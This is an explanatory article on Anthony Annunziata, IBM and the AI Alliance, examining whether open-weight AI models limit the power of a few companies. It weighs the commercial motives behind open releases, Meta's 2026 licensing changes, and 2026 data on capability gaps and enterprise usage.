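# Anthony Annunziata on open AI models as a check on concentrated power

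## Who Anthony Annunziata is and what he argues

Anthony Annunziata is a physicist who directs IBM's work on open AI and chairs the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and public bodies that promotes AI models anyone can download. He argues that such models let smaller firms, universities and countries build their own AI, which prevents a few companies from running it for everyone. His argument is part of a wider debate about power concentration, in which a few organisations decide who can build, use or change advanced AI, and on what terms. The debate exists because training the most capable models takes more computing power, data and specialist staff than most organisations can afford, and several of the companies that can afford it keep their models private.

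Annunziata is IBM's director of AI Open Innovation. He and IBM use "open innovation" to mean developing AI through models, data, software and research that many organisations share. According to his AI Conference speaker profile, *Anthony Annunziata*, he leads this effort across the company and turned IBM's product strategy towards open technologies. He holds a doctorate in applied physics from Yale and began his career researching superconductors and semiconductor devices. He then founded IBM's quantum computing business and later led an IBM software platform for AI-assisted science.

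### The AI Alliance

By the same account, Annunziata led the creation and launch of the AI Alliance with Meta. IBM and Meta announced it on 5 December 2023. The announcement listed more than 50 founding members and collaborators, among them the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and universities from Berkeley to Tokyo. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not on the list. The members planned to write safety tests for AI systems, support open models in many languages, improve the software that runs AI chips and brief policymakers.

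The AI Alliance's membership roughly quadrupled in two and a half years. Annunziata counted 117 member organisations in 22 countries in his September 2024 conference slides, *Open Source AI*. The figure passed 180 in June 2025, when the Alliance split into two non-profits, one for research and education and the other a trade association that promotes open-source AI to governments and industry (AI Alliance, 2025). By June 2026 it had more than 200 member organisations in 29 countries.

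Annunziata and a representative from Meta initially co-chaired both non-profits. In 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page lists Annunziata as sole chairman of the research body and shows no current Meta employee on either board.

### What "open" means

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) set during training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, usually through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model on the owner's computers. The owner of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and adapt it, though the training data and methods may stay secret.

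"Open-source model" is a disputed term. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read, change and share the code. That definition does not fit AI models neatly, because the code that runs a model is only a small part of what determines its behavior. To call a model open source in the strict sense, a developer must also be open about its training data and training code.

The AI Alliance's working definition, given in a statement on definitions, is less strict. It counts a model as open source if the developer releases the weights, the code for the model's architecture (its internal structure) and technical documentation, all under a permissive licence. A technically trained person must be able to use, modify, study and share the model. The Alliance also encourages developers to publish data sets, training code and intermediate versions to help researchers, but does not require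 them. Meta's Llama models, IBM's Granite models and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 all qualify.

The Alliance now uses "open source" for roughly what Annunziata, its chairman, had earlier called "open weight". His 2024 slides listed architecture, weights and documentation as the "minimum essentials" of an open-weight model, and he expected a definition of open-source AI to take longer.

The dispute over this definition affects who holds power. The Alliance warns that if lawmakers adopt too narrow a definition, developers will have less reason to release anything, and a few large companies may end up owning the best technology. But a loose definition lets a company take credit for openness while withholding what a competitor would need most. A person who has only the weights can run and alter a model, but cannot check what went into it or build its successor.

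### The argument

Annunziata tends to make his case in pieces, as he answers interviewers' questions. Taken together, his argument is that anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without its owner's permission, so more people can study it, adapt it and sell things they build on it. Once many people can do that, he argues, no small group can set the terms for everyone.

He gave his clearest account of why openness matters in June 2025, on IBM's weekly podcast *Mixture of Experts* (2025). He said the important thing is the ability "to understand it, to improve it, to adapt it", and to get value from it by using it as one sees fit. He called this a practical view. He was relaxed about the definition of open source, saying that a trained model is a little like data and a little like software, and that people will agree in time on what the term means for it.

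On the same podcast he came closest to describing the danger. Two years earlier, he recalled, AI had looked set to become something like a cloud service: "A few clouds would have the APIs", and everybody else would simply use them. He was pleased that things had gone differently. (The transcript, Learning Library's *NY Tech Week*, has no speaker labels, but the host goes on to discuss the point as Annunziata's.)

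When the host asked whether open models had already won, Annunziata gave a milder answer. He expects every organisation to use something proprietary in its AI systems. Some will rent closed models and run open ones alongside them, while others will build on open models and keep their trade secrets in the applications on top. This still supports a claim about power, though a narrower one than "open beats closed", namely that closed models can continue to exist, and even dominate some uses, as long as customers have alternatives.

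The first step of the argument is close to true by definition. The owner of a closed model can raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off, but can't do any of this to a copy already on the customer's own machine. However, the customer gets the next version only if the developer chooses to publish it. The AI Alliance conceded as much in April 2026, when it launched Project Tapestry, a plan to train a shared model across several countries while each keeps its data at home. The Alliance wrote that open-weight models have widened access, but that the core decisions about training data, objectives and design typically stay with the institutions that make the models.

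The last step in this argument is the most debatable. A few laboratories can set terms for everyone only if there is no adequate alternative to their models. The argument therefore depends on how close open models stay to the most capable models, and on whether someone with the money to train good models keeps giving them away.

### Firms

Annunziata says most about companies. His 2024 slides list five early predictions about open-source AI, each with his verdict:

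| Prediction | His verdict |
|---|---|
| Open-source AI will lag behind proprietary systems in capability | No |
| Open-source AI is dangerous and closed models are safe | No |
| Open models will set off broad innovation around them, as open-source software did | Yes |
| Businesses will prefer open-source AI | "Many do..." |
| Businesses will wait until the technology, law and policy settle down | No |

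These verdicts are short for such large questions, and the evidence is hard to weigh because the same sources appear under all five predictions, with no indication of which source supports which prediction. The sources include surveys by venture capital firms, reports by the data companies Snowflake and Databricks, Meta's own announcement of Llama 3.1, about 1,900 IBM customer projects and feedback from Alliance members. Most of these come from companies that sell AI or invest in it. They are fair evidence of what business customers were doing in 2024, but much weaker evidence on whether closed models are safer.

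The slides are more useful on how outsiders can add to a model. Annunziata's example was InstructLab, a project for improving open models with public contributions. Contributors supply source documents and an organised list of tasks. A "teacher" model turns these into millions of practice questions and answers, "critic" models remove the wrong, poor or prohibited ones, and a "student" model trains on the rest. An insurer or a hospital could use this method to give an existing model specialist knowledge without paying to train one from scratch. It could not do this with a closed model unless the model's owner offered the service.

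Annunziata also talks to businesses about trust. At an IBM event in Zurich about a year after the Alliance's launch, he presented open-source AI as a way to create a safe and trustworthy environment for the technology. TechRadar's *Knowledge and community* reports that he hopes open models such as IBM's Granite can help companies that want AI but worry about governance and privacy.

### Universities

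Annunziata himself says little about academia. The case for universities in the TechRadar article comes from the reporter, who writes that academic researchers had fallen behind private companies because they could not see how models process and use data, and that open models let them catch up.

Other speakers in Zurich gave most of the detail. Ivan Yamschikov, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, described openness as a spectrum and mocked closed developers whose argument amounts to "trust me bro". Elias Zamora Sillero, chief data officer of the football club Sevilla FC, said academics had shown businesses that open-source AI was reliable. Mary-Anne Hartley, who directs a laboratory for health and humanitarian technology, spoke by video link from a hospital in Kenya. She said that places with few resources had in the past gone without life-saving technology, and that open models let organisations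 like hers keep control of what they use.

Annunziata himself offers universities only the general principle. His slides list four freedoms (study, modify, use, share), with "study" first, and an API does not let researchers study a model's insides. Still, under the Alliance's definition, a researcher may get the weights and never see the training data, which falls short of the transparency promised in the TechRadar article.

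### Countries

Annunziata's argument about countries has become the most prominent part of his case. In 2025 he travelled to Hanoi to open the Alliance's Vietnamese chapter and gave an interview to VOV, Vietnam's state radio. He described open source as "a common foundation" on which people, companies and countries can build. He said Vietnam could take what the rest of the world had made and adapt it to its own language, culture, businesses and economic interests, and if this worked, other places could copy it. When the interviewer asked what IBM hoped to sell in Vietnam, he answered that open source was "right in our business model".

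He discussed Vietnam again on the June 2025 podcast, describing start-ups that customize open models for the local language and business environment. He also said that start-ups in Africa build for mobile phones and cannot do so by connecting to a large model that someone else hosts centrally.

He named no company in either case and gave no figures. He also overstated the African example, since phone applications call remotely hosted models all the time. The example works better for places where connections are poor or expensive, because a small model that runs on the device has an advantage there.

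By 2026 Annunziata was using the word "sovereignty" for what he wanted countries to keep. AI sovereignty means a country's or institution's ability to run, adapt and govern the AI it depends on without another party's permission. Having a model that works well in Vietnamese is not enough, because a start-up can adapt an open model to the language and still rely on a foreign company for the next release, the chips and the data centre.

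### The Alliance's economic case

The AI Alliance (2025) gave the fullest economic version of the argument in March 2025, when it answered the US government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The comment carries a note that it is not meant to reflect the views of any particular member, so it should not be attributed to Annunziata or IBM.

Its strongest point is that open models lower the cost of entry. Building a new model for one company's needs is often too expensive for a small or medium-sized business. An open model is usually free to obtain, and customising it costs less than starting from scratch, so whether a company can have a model suited to its needs no longer depends on its wealth alone. The Alliance adds that cloud providers can host open models for business customers. This again involves the cloud providers Annunziata recalls, but several of them can host the same model,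 and a dissatisfied customer can move it to another provider.

The Alliance also argues that open models increase competition. If more companies can build products on them, buyers have more choice and the market becomes less concentrated. Closed developers also have to compete with something free, which the Alliance says is "likely applying market pressure" on them to cut prices. This is plausible, but the Alliance supports it with a newspaper column by the economist Tyler Cowen and offers no price data. Its large productivity figures are even weaker evidence, because the estimate it takes from the consulting firm McKinsey, $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in economic growth, covers foundation models in general, both open and closed.

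In a footnote, the Alliance cites a 2023 *MIT Technology Review* article to show what is at stake if access closes. The article warns that the next breakthroughs would then belong to the richest laboratories. But it also gives a reason to doubt the Alliance's argument, because its headline attributes the open-source boom to "Big Tech's handouts" and raises the question of how long it will last. If that is right, open models' ability to check large companies depends on those companies' generosity.

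The Alliance wanted federal agencies to stop preferring proprietary models, and it opposed export controls on open ones. It also asked the government for a permanent National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers computing power and data. The Alliance was in effect admitting that free weights are of limited use to a university that cannot afford the machines to work with them.

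The comment also presents open models as a way to keep the United States in the lead, with other countries building on American technology and following American standards. In Hanoi, Annunziata described the same models as a common foundation for every country. Both can be true, but a government that wants independence may be uneasy about the advantage the United States is expected to gain.

### Darío Gil's sharper warning

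The Alliance's launch announcement did not attack anyone. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the shared tools would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". But Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) described the Alliance as "firing shots" at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Weiss's *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023) presented it as a challenge to the dominant companies.

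On the day the Alliance launched, Darío Gil (2023), then IBM's director of research, warned about concentration far more bluntly than Annunziata usually does. In *The future of AI is too important*, he wrote that AI was approaching "a fork in the road". One path came "dangerously close to creating consolidated control of AI" by a small number of companies with a closed, proprietary vision, and he expected it to lead to stifled innovation, hoarded benefits and questionable oversight. He described the other as a highway that belonged to the many, and said it would be built with help from the Alliance, which two large companies with products to sell had just founded.

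Gil cited as evidence the crisis at OpenAI a few weeks earlier, when the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The episode shows how much could depend on a quarrel inside one company, but it is little evidence of whether such companies would come to control the market or whether open models would stop them.

Gil was worried about who oversees AI, while Annunziata talks mostly about who can use it and earn a living from it. In 2023 Gil saw consolidated control as close, whereas in June 2025 Annunziata described it as a future that had failed to arrive. Annunziata put his case a little more strongly in June 2026, when he said that the knowledge used to build AI "does not live in any one organization" and that the most capable and trusted AI cannot live in one either. Two months earlier, the Alliance he chairs had written that development of the most capable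 models was increasingly concentrated in a small number of companies and regions.

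## The charge that the argument serves IBM and Meta

IBM makes most of its money from business software, computers and consulting, and Meta from advertising, rather than from selling access to AI models. Critics say that such companies give models away to help sell their other products, and then present the releases as a public good.

### Why a company would give a model away

The charge rests on the economics of complements. Two products are complements if people buy them together, so that demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. Cheap printers help sell ink, for example. The complements of an AI model include the computers a business needs to run it, the software to manage it and often the consultants to fit it to the company's work.

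Suppose a client has 100 to spend on an AI project. If the model costs 40, the client has 60 left for platforms and consulting. If the model is free, the client can spend all 100 on them.

A supplier gains from free models if its share of spending on platforms and consulting is larger than its share of spending on models. Suppose customers spend 100 in total, and one supplier receives a quarter of all spending on platforms and consulting but only a twentieth of spending on models. When the model costs 40, this supplier earns 15 from services and 2 from models, or 17 in total. When the model is free and customers spend the full 100 on services, it earns 25. A laboratory that sells only models and receives half of all spending on them would drop from 20 to zero.

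In practice, some clients would keep the money they saved, and a free model still costs money to run. But free models may also bring in clients who could not otherwise have afforded a project.

Mihai Criveti, a panellist on IBM's podcast, made the same point about the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, asking why a company would not "give away the recipe if you're selling the oven", according to IBM's episode notes.

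### What IBM sells around open models

IBM's main AI product is watsonx, a platform on which businesses build, run and monitor AI systems, using models from IBM or other developers. IBM's subsidiary Red Hat sells subscriptions to supported versions of open-source software, some of which runs many corporate data centres. IBM also has a large consulting business. A company that runs an open model on its own machines could be a customer of all three.

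IBM has also started selling Sovereign Core, a platform for customers that want to control where their AI runs and who can access it. In July 2026, the Indian news agency IANS reported that IBM would combine Sovereign Core with the multilingual AI software of Sarvam, an Indian start-up (*IBM-Sarvam AI Partnership Strengthens India's Sovereign Tech*). The partners are targeting government agencies and regulated companies, and plan to test uses, such as handling citizens' complaints, at an IBM centre in Lucknow.

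Three months later IBM announced Bharat Core and a partnership with India's IT ministry. Hindustan Times' *IBM partners with MeitY to boost India's deep-tech startups* (2026) describes the company's "strong pitch for Digital Swaraj". *Swaraj* means self-rule and was a watchword of India's independence movement. Annunziata's employer therefore sells governments the AI sovereignty he argues countries need.

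He is open about the connection. In one answer to VOV, he called open source "right in our business model" and said that IBM was "committed to open-source as the basis for everything we do in AI", that its products are built on open source, and that he saw "a big opportunity for us here".

He was more specific about where profits will be made on the June 2025 podcast. He said that profit margin "will be in layers, above models", just as it is in the layers above computing hardware. (The remark is attributed to him by elimination. IBM's notes list three guests, and the Learning Library transcript shows that Sarah Amos had just spoken and that the host turned next to Ash Minhas.) He added that investors were overconfident about AI, and that "many of us will benefit from overconfidence" because the money speeds up progress. This view suits a company that earns its margin above the models, since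 other people's overspending makes the models better and cheaper.

IBM benefits from having good models to build on, whether or not they are open. In 2025 it partnered with Anthropic, whose models are closed, and IBM's podcast notes advertise a paper on how the two companies are securing AI systems for businesses.

### What Meta gained from Llama

Meta's gains were less direct, because it does not sell consulting or business platforms on IBM's scale. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. He expected outside developers to build tools and make efficiency improvements that Meta could use. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, the way it had depended on Apple's phones.

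According to The Next Web (2026), Llama became the foundation for thousands of applications, research projects and competing products. But its licence gave Meta some protection against its largest rivals by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

### The critics and their targets

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known academic version of the case in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that open models have benefits, because outsiders can examine, reuse and build on them. But they argue that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, since a few large companies still control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers.

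They also argue that companies can use openness to strengthen their position. Meta created PyTorch, the free software that much of the field uses to build its models. Developers who learn it tend to produce work that fits easily into Meta's systems. A company that presents itself as open may also persuade lawmakers to regulate it more lightly.

A 2024 report by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, supports the point about computing power. It noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds.

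Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, were more worried about what happens later. In June 2023 they warned, without naming any company, of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a company uses open software to attract business, gathers data and grows large, then closes its system so that customers can't easily leave and competitors can't get in.

Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, pointed to the agency's lawsuit against Meta in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024). The suit alleged that Facebook had let outside developers build apps that connected to it and later restricted those that challenged it. That case concerned a social network, but Khan also warned that an AI developer can publish a model's weights under a licence that stops others from using the model to compete.

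Journalists raised doubts on the day the AI Alliance launched. In *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that large companies had been accused of falsely claiming openness while using their products to entrench themselves. She quoted researchers who had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". She suggested that Meta was trying to change the ideals of open source because it did not meet them.

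Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of AI research at IBM, told Lazzaro that the Alliance had no definition of "open" yet and would explore different levels of it. He also said that its members could together "drive the narrative in a way that makes sense to all of us". The Alliance later adopted a definition that counts Llama as open source, so Lazzaro's suspicion was reasonable. But she also noted that many members were academic or public institutions, which have no advertising or consulting business to protect.

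None of these critics names Annunziata. They are criticising companies, and the charge reaches him through his posts at IBM and the Alliance.

### Meta changes course

If Meta opened its models because it had none to sell, it should become less open once it has some to sell. That is mostly what happened in 2026.

| 2026 | Meta's model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Kept private |
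| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept private |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Kept private until October |
| August | Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model | Published |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Kept private at release |
| October | Muse Wonder | Kept private |
| October | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Published, with commercial limits |

At first, only selected partners could use Muse Spark through an API, which, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals were selling. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web read the decision to keep the model closed as commercial, reasoning that a company that publishes its innovations while trying to catch up gives its rivals an advantage. Gartner's *First Take* (2026) likewise called it a move to a proprietary strategy, intended to boost Meta's advertising business and to compete with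 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By July, when Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, it had its own API for developers.

Meta then returned to releasing some of its models openly. Scott (2026) reported in *Meta (NASDAQ: META) Launches Muse Glimmer Model* that the company published Muse Glimmer in August, while Zuckerberg pressed for changes to US policy on open-weight models. In September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which it presented in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) as part of giving everyone "access to the best models".

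A few days earlier, though, Meta had announced Muse Wonder, a stronger model than Muse Spark Open, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Safety may well have played a part, since Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it.

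Safety does not explain the licence, however. Developers may adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software for free, but a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes a threshold. Riley (2026) puts the threshold at $20 million over 12 months in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, while Lambert (2026) puts it at $20 million a month in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Either way, the condition affects companies that could compete with Meta's own API, whereas Llama's old threshold mainly affected other technology giants.

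Lambert, who writes about open models, also objects that the licence covers the model's outputs, which leaves developers unsure whether they may train other models on them. He expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He adds that other developers of open models now set similar revenue limits to take a share of what hosting companies earn.

Meta's conduct only partly fits the FTC's "open first, closed later" warning. Meta closed its most advanced models, but it could not withdraw the copies of Llama people had already downloaded, and within months it was publishing weights again. Customers who disliked the new terms could switch to another developer's open model. A more accurate criticism is that Meta now publishes models a step behind the ones it keeps closed.

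### IBM stays open

IBM has been steadier, releasing its Granite language models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them without a revenue limit or an acceptable-use policy. The company was still extending the series in September 2026, when its podcast covered Granite 4.2.

This counts in IBM's favour, but less than it seems to. We would expect the same behaviour from the example of the client with 100 to spend, because a company that earns little from selling models loses little by giving them away. IBM's treatment of a product it sells is a harder test. In June 2023 IBM's subsidiary Red Hat limited the full source code of its main product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, to customers. Other organisations had been using the code, until then public, to make free copies of the product. Red Hat still published the code of a closely related development version and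 complied with the licences, but it became less open where openness was costing it sales.

### How far the charge goes

A company can profit from a true claim. A vaccine manufacturer, for example, makes money by saying that its vaccine works, and trials can show whether it does. IBM's interest likewise has no bearing on whether open models limit anyone's power, though it is a good reason to discount evidence that IBM or the AI Alliance selected, such as the vendor surveys in Annunziata's 2024 slides.

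The closed laboratories also have a commercial interest, because a law against publishing the weights of powerful models would remove free competitors to their products, whether or not it made anyone safer. Supporters of open models accuse these laboratories of self-interest in return. The summary of a July 2026 episode of the podcast Intelligent Machines (2026), in which Mozilla's chief technology officer discussed his report on open-source AI, refers to growing efforts at "regulatory capture" by the leading AI companies, or attempts to shape the rules in their own favour. If motive were enough to dismiss an argument, it would rule out the arguments on both sides.

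Several organisations with much less to sell also favour openness, including Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, and the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The Initiative supports open AI but rejects Meta's use of the term, and has said repeatedly that Llama's licence does not qualify as open source. Civil-rights groups have their own reasons for favouring openness. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for enforcing civil-rights law, requiring tests and audits, and passing privacy laws rather than imposing blanket restrictions on publishing model weights.

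Regulators have come to similar conclusions. Khan, who was suing Meta at the time, made an argument very close to Annunziata's. She said open-weight models could free start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", and that developers who use them are less exposed to a sudden rise in API prices. In July 2024 the NTIA (2024) also recommended that the government embrace openness while monitoring the risks of powerful models.

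But these officials claimed less than the Alliance does. Khan's support depended on who owns a model and the terms of its license. The NTIA's report called the effect of open weights on industry concentration uncertain. Independent opinion therefore gives good support to the claim that open models make it easier for small companies to build products, but much weaker support to the claim that they prevent a few companies from dominating AI.

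The charge is right only in predicting that a developer's commercial interest will largely determine which models it opens, and for how long. IBM will probably keep Granite open while it earns far more from software and consulting than it could from selling models. Meta will probably keep its best models closed while it is trying to sell them or win users with them. Self-interest is in one way a sounder basis for open models than generosity, because IBM does not have to be generous to keep releasing them. But a company's interests can change quickly, as Meta's did. A hospital or ministry that builds on an open model can therefore better judge whether it will get the next version from how the developer makes money than from what the developer says about openness.

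## Whether open models limit the leading laboratories

A customer who can leave has some power over a supplier. If a bank can run an open model for most of what it now buys from a closed laboratory, the laboratory has to offer a price and terms good enough to keep the bank. This pressure exists even if the bank never switches, as long as the laboratory believes it could.

### What a customer will pay to stay

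Suppose a firm uses a closed model to answer customers' questions. Running an open model instead would cost $0.5 million a year. Switching would add $0.2 million for new software and staff time, and the open model's weaker results would lose the firm $0.1 million in business. Leaving would therefore cost $0.8 million in the first year, so the firm will pay its closed supplier no more than that.

Now suppose the firm does more demanding work, and the open model's weaker results would lose it $2 million. The open model costs no more to run than before, but the cap on what the closed supplier can charge rises to $2.7 million, over three times the earlier cap, because its model is better.

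A firm that plans ahead can lower the cap a little because it pays the switching cost only once. Over four years, the first cap falls to $0.65 million a year. But the firm still bears the loss from weaker results every year until open models catch up.

The same reasoning applies to terms other than price. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it silently passed some requests to a weaker model if they looked like attempts to train a competing system. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the practice visible within days. The practice did not affect researchers who ran an open model themselves. However, Anthropic seems to have changed course because of public criticism rather than a loss of customers.

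### How far behind open models are

In his 2024 slides, Annunziata answered "No" to the prediction that open-source AI would lag behind proprietary systems. Taken literally, his answer was wrong, though the lag was short. One of his sources was Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the largest version of Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release.

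Raschka, who writes about how language models work, takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newest model had scored 368 by then. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

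Most other measurements give a longer gap. The research group Epoch AI measures the gap with its own index of general capability, and its *Open-weight models* page also covers narrower skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 tests, some with published questions and some with secret ones.

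| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
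| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public scores flatter open models, probably because developers can train on the published questions or similar ones. A business's own work is more like a secret test. All these figures also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. Customers who can leave limit what a laboratory can charge for a model it sells, but they do little to limit what it does with one it keeps for itself.

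How much a few months' lag matters depends on the task. A firm that sorts invoices may lose nothing by using the best model from a few months ago. But the newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". On that view, open models cap the price of capabilities that are already some months old, while closed laboratories can charge more for new ones.

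Customers can sometimes close the gap themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, describes how the legal software company Harvey trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further on legal work. The resulting model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters adapted an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and moved document review from Claude to that model. Annunziata says open models are for this kind of adaptation, and in both cases a closed laboratory lost work or faced a new rival.

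### Chinese companies supply the strongest competition

Neither firm built on a model from IBM or Meta. According to Nolan, Hugging Face found that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro even ranked above Muse Wonder, the model Meta had kept closed. IBM makes much smaller models. The Granite language models in Annunziata's 2024 slides had between 3 and 7 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion.

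This partly helps Annunziata's argument. A downloaded model works the same way wherever it came from, and the competition no longer depends on Meta's willingness to release its models. But a customer whose security rules or local laws rule out Chinese models has to compare closed models with Amazon's Ergo. By Raschka's measure, that doubles the gap, which raises the amount the customer will pay to stay with a closed laboratory.

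The supply of open models could also shrink. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of illicitly distilling Claude Fable, according to Defense One's *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. If Moonshot depends on distillation, some of the competition closed laboratories face comes from their own products, and the gap between open and closed models could widen if those laboratories learn to prevent it. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025.

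The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is not especially cheap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot charges as much for it as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, though half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. Few customers could avoid Moonshot's price by running the model themselves, because it would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight. Most will rent it from a hosting company, and Moonshot has sought up to 30% of what American cloud providers earn from the earlier Kimi K3.

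### What businesses use and what they pay for

On the June 2025 podcast, the host asked Annunziata about a Linux Foundation report's findings that 89% of organisations had some open-source component in their AI systems and 63% used an open model. "Of course they are", he replied about the first figure, according to the Learning Library transcript, pointing out that Linux and PyTorch are open source. He called the second figure a healthy sign of growth. But that figure is a share of organisations, so a company that has tried one open model counts as much as one that uses only open models.

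Better data became available in 2026. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to many models. It counts tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers usually bill. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. It reached 56% in August and had passed 70% when heise online (2026) reported on it in October. The data company Databricks saw a similar change among the thousands of business customers it tracks, whose open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026).

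Most spending still goes to closed models. In June, open-weight models earned under 4% of the money spent through Vercel's gateway, while four American laboratories took 95%. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that the open share was still only 14% by August. Customers seem to send routine work to cheap open models and keep paying for closed ones where mistakes would be serious. Anthropic took at least 72% of June spending on coding agents, one of the uses Vercel considers most consequential.

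Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. But it also cites a Vercel figure that teams making more than 10 million requests a month regularly use 35 models on average, which helps explain the speed of the change. Moving a task from one model to another is routine for these teams, so the switching cost in the example above may be close to zero.

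It is harder to tell whether closed laboratories have had to cut their prices. In June, as open models gained share quickly, the price of closed frontier models on Vercel's gateway rose by about 12% per token. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price across all models fell by 23.2% in August. But an average falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no supplier changes a price. At June's prices, raising the open share from 29% to 56% would by itself cut the average by about a third. Customers benefit either way, but the August figure doesn't show that any laboratory cut its prices.

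Data from Ramp, which manages companies' spending, suggest the same thing. Nolan reports that in July, 6.1% of the businesses buying AI through Ramp paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found no reduction yet in spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, but he thought Claude Fable 5 had hit a price ceiling, since it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Open models may partly explain that, but so may cheaper closed models, including Anthropic's own, and Fable 5 had only just come back on sale after a government suspension.

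Some large companies were moving away from open models at the start of the year. The Decoder reported that more than a third of respondents to a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz preferred closed models, and that this preference was growing. Annunziata had used the firm's 2024 survey as a source for his slides.

Investors have mostly backed the closed laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Investors would probably not have committed so much if they expected open models to hold down these companies' prices permanently. They could be wrong, and Axios describes open models as a threat to their returns. But the same reporter warned of disaster for such investors in early 2025, after the Chinese company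 DeepSeek's breakthrough, and both laboratories' revenues then grew enormously. The investment also pays for the computing power that keeps closed models ahead.

### Universities need more than weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can trace how it produces an answer, retrain it and measure what changes, and repeat a colleague's experiment on exactly the same model years later. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in the Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

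With open weights, a university department can study a finished model and adapt a small one, but it can't test a new idea about how to train a frontier model. It would need to train one, and the weights don't provide the computing power to do that.

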